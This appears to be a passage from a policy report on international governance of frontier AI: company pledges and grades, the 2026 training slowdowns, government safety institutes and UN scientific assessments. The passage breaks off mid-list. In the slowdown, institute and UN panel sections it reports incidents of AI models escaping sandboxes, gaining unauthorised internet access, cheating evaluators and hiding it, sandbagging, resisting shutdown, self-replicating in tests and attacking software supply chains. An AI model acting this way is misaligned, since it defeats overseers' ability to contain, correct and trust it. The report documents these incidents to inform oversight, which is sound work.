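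The companies argue, reasonably, that if a careful developer stops and a careless one does not, the careless one will have the most advanced model and the careful one will have less money and influence to improve matters. But the Seoul sentence about not developing a model has no exception for what competitors do, and these companies signed it when the competition was already fierce. The companies' conditions also create a problem when combined. If one company will stop only while it leads, and another will relax its safeguards when a rival does, both can follow their own policies without either stopping. Such promises could still support a joint pause if the companies could check on one another, but at present they can't.

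Other revisions added protections. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models that only its own staff use. The last addition matters for loss of control because a model can do damage inside a company long before the public sees it. Meta added provisions on loss of control, and Anthropic committed to third-party audits. The reviewers credited much of this but judged the industry's attempts at preventing catastrophe "entirely inadequate".

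The institute noted that deadlines for complying with American and European law were approaching at the time. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also have to write such a framework anyway. It is hard to say how much of the new material companies would have published without those laws.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

No official body checks whether companies keep the Seoul commitments. The most extensive outside assessment comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in 2023 called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Its researchers collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies, and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company in each area from A to F, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

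| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D |
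| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Not graded |

The industry's weakest area in the Future of Life Institute's table was "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI. No company scored above D+ in it. Developers rely heavily on interpretability (examining a model's internal workings) and on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The institute's panel objected that detecting a problem does not prevent it.

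The comments on individual companies are more useful than the grades for judging the Seoul procedure. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so its thresholds were not binding. Google DeepMind had not made clear which internal body could halt a release independently of its executives. OpenAI's leadership could overrule its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews whether safeguards are adequate. All three companies have published frameworks, but at each one the people who want to release a model may also make the final decision on whether it is too dangerous.

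A company can get an F from this panel without having broken a promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba made no promise at Seoul, and the overall grades cover matters such as watermarks and harm to present-day users. The experts saw only the test results that companies chose to disclose, so a company that works carefully but publishes little will probably do badly. Several panel members are also known for their warnings about AI. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". A panel of industry engineers might have given higher grades. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the seven panel members disagreed.

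The Index has a clear advantage over company reports because the same people apply the same questions to every developer. It is less certain whether the Index changes what companies do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing more detail on how it identifies risks, but the institute does not establish that Meta published it to improve its grade.

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's questionnaire

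Companies can also report on themselves. In October 2023 the G7 published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. It lists eleven actions, including testing for risks and labelling AI-generated content. The risks to test for include models copying themselves or training other models. The code doesn't set a risk threshold or require developers to stop development.

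The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) turned the code into a questionnaire in February 2025. Companies describe how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes their answers online. About twenty organisations filed in the first round, in spring 2025, but no Chinese developer did. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did several Japanese companies such as NTT, NEC and Fujitsu, many of them known more for applying AI than for building frontier models.

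The answers mostly describe policies and teams in prose. For example, companies say that they try to provoke harmful behaviour before release (red-teaming) and that they have internal risk committees. Each company chooses how much detail to give, so readers cannot easily rank the companies or tell whether a test was hard to pass. OECD staff and other researchers have compared the answers, and governments, customers and competitors can read them, but nobody inspects the companies to check whether the answers are true.

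A questionnaire about what a company already does gives it little reason to do anything else. It may mainly affect firms without a safety team, by making them notice questions they can't answer. Reports from the few companies that build frontier models add little to the frameworks those companies had already published.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems, six American companies signed a new pledge with Donald Trump at the White House, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*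 (Basu, 2026).

According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate what internal and external auditors report. The accord also states that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called it "morally binding", suggested that a committee of about ten people would monitor the effort, and said he would name someone to oversee it.

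All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, which commit a company to setting thresholds and stopping if it cannot stay below them. The terms of the accord that the AP reported concern controls and auditing rather than thresholds. But the accord promises an external auditor, while the Seoul commitments let a company exclude outsiders altogether as long as it says so.

The companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to, as Rugaber and colleagues pointed out. Anthropic, for example, had committed to third-party audits before the summer. The promise could require substantial work from others. Months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had told Google DeepMind to arrange an independent audit and Meta to establish a way of auditing its safety framework, and they had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The accord will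 have made a difference if those three companies hire auditors with proper access and act on the results. Auditors would be less useful if they were only allowed to check whether a company follows its own rules, because a company with weak rules could pass.

The accord's signatories disagreed about how much it achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote as though the matter were settled, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump had promised that morning never to stifle the technology. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard was sceptical, and told the AP that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern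 California, was more favourable and thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

Experience with similar promises gives the sceptics some support. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let the British government test models before release. About six months later, three of them had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

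### The slowdowns of 2026

No joint pledge required the 2026 decisions that most directly affected training. OpenAI acted first. In August it paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company cited security and alignment concerns.

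On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that called on the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that spending on safety was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He expected progress to "still seem fast". Within nine hours, Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

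The call had support inside the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing down AI if that became necessary. The signatories did not promise to slow down themselves.

Both companies described their actions in September as a slowdown. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and Altman cut back OpenAI's development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". On 28 September, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports a September delay in training OpenAI's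 most powerful models, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This may be a second interruption to training or a continuation of the one in August.

Anthropic gave no dates for its own slowdown until 30 November, when it postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage in building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Amodei said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He also said that no security incident had prompted the delay. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

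OpenAI had a strong reason to stop regardless of the Seoul commitments, because its own model had just escaped. News accounts of its decision mention the escape but not a threshold. The decision looks more like a reaction to the escape than a step the company had agreed to in advance. OpenAI's principles may have moved closer to the Seoul text as a result. Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should put off training a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" for human control (EconoTimes, *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*, 2026). But he has also said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

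Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a choice, because the company moved a date it had set and lost time to competitors without an accident forcing it to. The decision also fits its revised policy, under which a company with a lead may give up some of it for safety. In his September essay, Amodei applied the same reasoning to countries, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because slowing further would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

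Critics suspected other motives. In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal would prove to be a bid for favourable regulation or "an election-season psyop". Anthropic's delay came almost four weeks after the November midterm elections, which counts against the second charge. It doesn't settle the first, because control of Congress was about to change and pressure for new restrictions was growing, which still gave companies a reason to show that they could restrain themselves. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, however sincere Amodei might be.

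Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule in November. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait is shorter than the six-week delay, but it applies to every such model, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

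Outsiders cannot check such a rule, because they would have to know when training ended, whether the model counted as an advance and what Anthropic's researchers did with it over the next two weeks. The November essay that announced the rule, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also sets out what Amodei wants from legislators. A blog post about the essay, Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles in it: risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit, pacing in general, and evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Such an evaluator could see whether researchers started using a new model on day 3 or day 15.

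## Government safety institutes and their network

A safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Some are among the few outsiders who can examine a frontier model before its release. The UK and the United States announced the first two institutes around the Bletchley summit, and in November 2024 nine countries and the EU linked theirs in an international network. The institutes have continued through a change of US president and several name changes. But they depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and neither the British nor the American institute can stop a release.

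### How an institute tests a model

Safety institutes need access to a model before they can test it. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gets access through agreements with developers. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before public release. Some of this work takes place in classified environments, according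 to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has voluntary partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A developer faces no penalty for withholding a model from the institute. After the Bletchley summit, most of the companies that had promised the British government access to their models were slow to provide it.

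The testers' next step depends on the ability they want to measure. To measure a model's knowledge, they ask it questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI. Each question has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best was right roughly 67% of the time. The models often identified a question's potential harmful use but answered it anyway. Scale keeps the questions secret because models do too well on tests that were in their training data.

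To find out what a model can do, testers give it tools and a task inside a sandbox and then read the record of its actions. A score alone can mislead. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. It also found that models solve harder tasks when given more computing power than standard tests allow, so a low score may only reflect the test's limit on computing power.

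All this is independent evaluation, meaning that the testers do not work for the developer or rely on it for the results, though they need it to give them access to the model.

The British institute publishes many of its test findings, while American practice has become more secretive. In June, Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that created a second route for testing, which covers only cyber abilities. Developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are powerful enough, and agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

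The White House finalised its voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres the government already funds assess the standards, and that federal agencies with security clearance keep the final decision.

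The executive order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The British institute has no power to block a model either. Both institutes can only tell the developer what they found and hope that it acts. Their public reports reveal little about whether a developer would act. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but they published the results after customers were using both models, and readers could not tell whether a worse result would have delayed either release.

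### The British and American institutes compared

Both bodies were originally called the "AI Safety Institute". The British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to cover loss of control. A month later it outlined technical work on "misuse and loss of control", and in May it published a full research agenda.

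The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. Its mandate has changed more than its name. According to NIST's document of the same name, the centre should concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and the mandate does not mention loss of control. The centre should also compare American systems with those of adversaries and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

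| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Leadership in late 2026 | Permanent director | Acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Loss of control | A stated research subject | Not named in the mandate |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

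The British institute had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and has since grown to more than 100 technical staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's and calls the centre "tiny".

In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to establish the American centre in law, with $20 million a year. A statute would make it harder for each administration to rename, redirect or close the centre. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the work would cost, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

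The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politicians could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

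In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August Congress began asking about the halt. After the reported order, the centre still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with the British, Kimi K3. NIST has also issued practices for handling incidents while companies train and test models, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. The main loss seems to be public results on American models, which include the most capable ones.

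### What British testers have found about control

UK AISI has published measurements of models' abilities and of their tendency to use those abilities against people's intentions, which are two of the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set out.

The institute has studied self-replication in particular detail. If a model can copy itself to a computer that its developer does not control, switching off the original no longer stops it. The institute's RepliBench test divides the process into four stages: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, installing a copy, and keeping it running. The test was released in April 2025 with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The institute concluded that models at the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but could already do many parts of the process.

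UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were good at obtaining money and computing power, but worse at installing copies and maintaining access to them. The tests use simplified settings, and UK AISI warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to without being told. The figures are also more than a year old, and the field changes quickly.

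The Trends Report also covered sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The institute found that models could sometimes do this when asked to, but it had seen no evidence of models trying it spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Sandbagging matters for every capability threshold because a model that hid an ability would appear to fall below the threshold.

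In 2026 the institute has focused more on whether models misbehave when given the opportunity. It released a test of whether agents can break out of a sandbox and studied whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. In another experiment, an agent inside a sandbox worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and part of the institute's research schedule, despite measures meant to prevent this. An agent that can work out this much may also recognise when it is being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

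On 28 September the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This is evidence of a worse tendency in a newer model, though it comes from a single simulated evaluation. OpenAI had published its own account of its tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 3 September. Six days later it added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

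### The Network and its joint tests

Government officials and technical experts launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. India, which hosted the 2026 summit, is not a member.

Members ran three joint tests in the Network's first year:

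- For the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, on academic knowledge, invented answers and the use of several languages. Small differences in method, and in how each team ran the model, changed the scores.
- In early 2025 every member except the United States took part in a test of two models in ten languages, from Japanese to Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts to see whether the models would, for example, help with crimes or violate privacy. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others.
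- In July 2025 the same nine members reported on tests of AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in how well the models did.

None of these exercises set out to measure loss of control. The agent tests came closest, because a system escaping human control might break into computers. But the exercises did show why joint testing is useful. If three competent teams get different scores from the same model, they need to agree on a measurement method before an international threshold can mean much.

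The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK also took over as coordinator. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published two months later, the members agreed that evaluators should state what they are testing for, let others repeat their work, give uncertainty estimates and describe their findings in language policymakers can understand.

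They could not agree on whether a test should start from a risk model, a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm. This matters for loss of control because a high score on obtaining cloud computing is worrying only if people have some idea of how a model might use that computing to escape their control. Without such a theory, governments could have comparable scores but no view on which ones indicate danger.

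The Network's first guide to best practice followed in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide advises outside evaluators on how to choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep records. Individual institutes have also published their own papers. The Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help attackers. The French institute recommends asking, before any test, which decision its result could change. Few published evaluations of frontier models would easily meet that standard, because no government has said what it would do at a given score.

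The members plan more guidance, especially on agents. Japan AISI addresses loss of control more directly in its own work on incidents. It assumes that incidents are inevitable and proposes judging AI systems partly by whether people can see what a system is doing and contain it when its behaviour becomes uncontrollable.

### China outside the Network

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented in Paris at the time of the February 2025 summit. It represents China in international discussions. It is a group of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a single government office with its own testing staff like UK AISI. The British accounts of the Network's meetings in San Diego and Seoul mention guests from industry and, in Seoul, civil society, but no Chinese institute.

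Members of the Network can test many Chinese models without Beijing's help because the developers publish the weights. In July 2026 UK AISI found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The British and American institutes then found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models. But these tests come after release, when nobody can recall the weights, and they don't cover models that Chinese companies use only internally.

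Governments have reasons to keep the Network small. American companies might share less if they thought their results could reach Chinese competitors, and CAISI is mandated to look for backdoors and hidden foreign influence in adversaries' systems. But the Network's guidance covers subjects such as scoring and record-keeping and is already public, so Chinese testers could help write the next guide without seeing any confidential model. If the United States and China ever want to agree on a threshold, they will need test results that both trust, and their testers have had little practice producing such results together.

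### How durable the institutes are

The institutes are arguably the most lasting result of the summits. They have employees, budgets and published work, and they have been steadier than the summits themselves, whose agendas changed with each host. The Trump administration rejected much of the earlier talk about AI safety, yet it kept the American institute and increased the number of developers with testing agreements from two to five. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

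That claim is much stronger for the UK than for the US. The American centre still exists as an office, but it has an acting director and $10 million a year, and it has published few results on American models. The British institute can still publish unwelcome findings about those models, but the American companies it works with could end the arrangement.

Voluntary access lets engineers hand over an unfinished model and answer questions without lawyers negotiating what a statute requires, and testers see things that a company might not disclose to a regulator. But developers have the most reason to delay or limit access when they expect a bad result, which is when testing matters most. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors".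 "Entirely" goes too far, given what UK AISI has published about GPT-6 Astra, but the criticism is fair for any model that a company does not share.

Giving the institutes a veto over products would require a legal standard for using it, and none exists for loss of control. Developers might also be less frank with the institutes if they held that power. A separate regulator could instead use the institutes' findings to decide whether to block a product, provided companies were required to give the institutes access.

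The drift towards security and competitiveness has had different effects in different countries. In Britain, research on control expanded after the institute changed its name. UK AISI now tests the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models, and its Alignment Project has raised £27 million and chosen a first group of 60 research projects. The drift is more serious in the United States, because a centre that concentrates on "demonstrable" risks has little reason to study a danger that has not yet materialised. The drift has also reached the Network. NIST (2026) said in February that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

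Security work can still help with loss of control, and the testers need it themselves. UK AISI sometimes gives a model open internet access and turns off some of its safety filters to see what it can do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in one such test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in the summer of 2026. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests, but said in October that some of that work was unfinished.

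## Shared scientific assessments

Governments will struggle to agree on a threshold for loss of control while they disagree about what AI systems can do. Since 2023 they have backed three efforts to build a shared account of the science: the International AI Safety Report, a scientific panel at the United Nations (UN), and the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities written by scientists from rival countries and companies.

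Experts decide the wording of all three without any government's approval. This has let them work quickly and write frankly about loss of control, but governments can ignore what they write.

The three also have people in common, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee in Singapore. Sören Mindermann, scientific adviser to the chair of the Safety Report, was also a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore text.

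### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park asked for the *International AI Safety Report*. According to an encyclopedia article of the same name, 96 experts contributed to the first edition, published on 29 January 2025 to inform the Paris summit. For the second edition, published in February 2026, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one person to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Bengio and colleagues state that the independent experts together had full discretion over the content, so a government can comment through its nominee but cannot remove text.

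The experts summarise existing research and run no tests of their own, so they depend on what developers, safety institutes and academics choose to publish.

The definition of loss of control broadened slightly between the editions. In 2025 the experts described AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In 2026 they also included cases in which people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. The newer definition covers a disaster that engineers could end only by a step as drastic as shutting down a large part of the internet. It is also a little easier to apply because people can estimate a cost, though the experts did not say what counts as extreme.

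The first edition of the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems were getting better at undermining control but could not yet escape it. Because a year was a long time to wait for the next assessment, a "Key Update" in October 2025 covered what recent advances meant for risk. The second edition reported that some models could recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some give it only a modest chance but take it seriously because the harm could be great. More testing of today's models can only partly resolve the disagreement, because much of it concerns systems that nobody has built.

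Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for clear proof, it may come too late to help.

### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its main task is to produce an annual summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Its co-chairs also answer questions from the Assembly up to twice a year.

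Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them all in February 2026. The UN record shows 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

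The United States had asked for the recorded vote and objected strongly to the Panel's creation. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, regretted that the matter had come to a vote. Two Americans and two Chinese nonetheless serve on the Panel, along with members from Russia, Iran and India. All members serve in a personal capacity for three years. Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines are the co-chairs.

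The Panel first met in New York on 3 March 2026. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, and Bengio spoke for the Panel at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the following week. According to Johnson, in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, Bengio told delegates that tests had shown frontier models could deceive people. The Panel released a thematic brief, a shorter paper on a single subject, on 21 September. UN (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

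### What the Panel has found about control

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already break them. In laboratory tests, models had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

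Two of the Panel's observations bear on how officials write rules. The first is that laws and policies often call for human oversight, but nobody has turned it into a requirement that an inspector could measure. The second is that testing agents one at a time cannot reveal dangers that appear only when several agents interact.

The preliminary report represents a broad consensus, but members don't have to endorse every point in it. The Assembly limited the Panel to non-military uses of AI, which leaves a large gap in the report's scope. For example, the Panel's mandate would not cover an army losing control of an AI system in a weapon.

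The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covers AI agents that broke into computer systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between May and July 2026. It describes agents that got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel relied on disclosures from the two companies, an investigation by METR and wider research.

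Bengio said in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the three conditions for loss of control (ability, a misaligned goal and opportunity) had now come together in a real system. This is a stronger claim than any in either edition of the Safety Report, but Bengio did not say that people had lost control, and they did stop the agents.

Whether the episode counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The Panel's definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system, regardless of how hard it would be to regain control. One could argue that OpenAI's agents met this definition for a time. That would be much harder to argue under the Safety Report's definition. Bengio leads both groups, which published their different definitions within eight months of each other.

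The Panel described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage their risks, but it made no recommendations and left governments to choose. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

### Criticism of the brief and of the Panel

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Panel treated a company's failure as a technical puzzle. They argue that the system worked as built, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing its rules weakly. They would start from corporate liability, which doesn't depend on a contested theory about catastrophe.

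Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's language. At one point the Panel wrote that agents had "willingly" risked their reward for the benefit of the group, citing the agents' own word "sacrifice". Tucker and colleagues reply that a model's written reasoning shows only which text is plausible given its training data and the context, and is not evidence of a motive.

The Panel had anticipated some of this. It explained that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, and in the UN's announcement it named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. On liability, it thought courts would struggle with causation, the standard of reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover. These difficulties are real, but they are no reason to excuse a developer for a badly secured test, and Tucker and colleagues have a good point here. However,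 liability alone would not establish whether better security will still contain an agent that understands the safeguards and plans around them.

Other critics question the Panel's independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the Panel of people who know how frontier models work, because industry funds much of the research. This makes clear rules on conflicts of interest more necessary, but the resolution that created the Panel did not set out how its members should adopt rules of procedure.

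Bengio's own role adds to the confusion. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for licensing frontier AI in a speech to the Council on 23 September, two days after the Panel published its brief, which made no recommendations. A government that opposes licensing may now suspect that the Panel's science leads towards licensing.

### The Singapore Consensus

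Singapore's government asked scientists which problems most need research, an easier question because they can answer it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting and already had a section on assessing loss-of-control risk. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition, which followed a meeting in May 2026. The writers drew on the International AI Safety Report, circulated a draft to all participants and revised it over several rounds.

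The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Others come from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research body, but none come from the American institute. China is not a member of the Network of safety institutes, so this is one of the few documents on control that people from all these organisations have worked on together. They contributed as individuals, and their employers have made no commitments.

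*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that assessing the risk is "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". To make assessment more concrete, it proposes measuring the abilities that an escape would require, such as evading oversight, obtaining money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks and doing AI research. It also recommends measuring how often, and why, a model uses these abilities. Experiments on self-copying and resistance to shutdown have begun to provide such data, though each shows only one component of the risk.

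For policymakers, the contributors list these priorities on loss of control:

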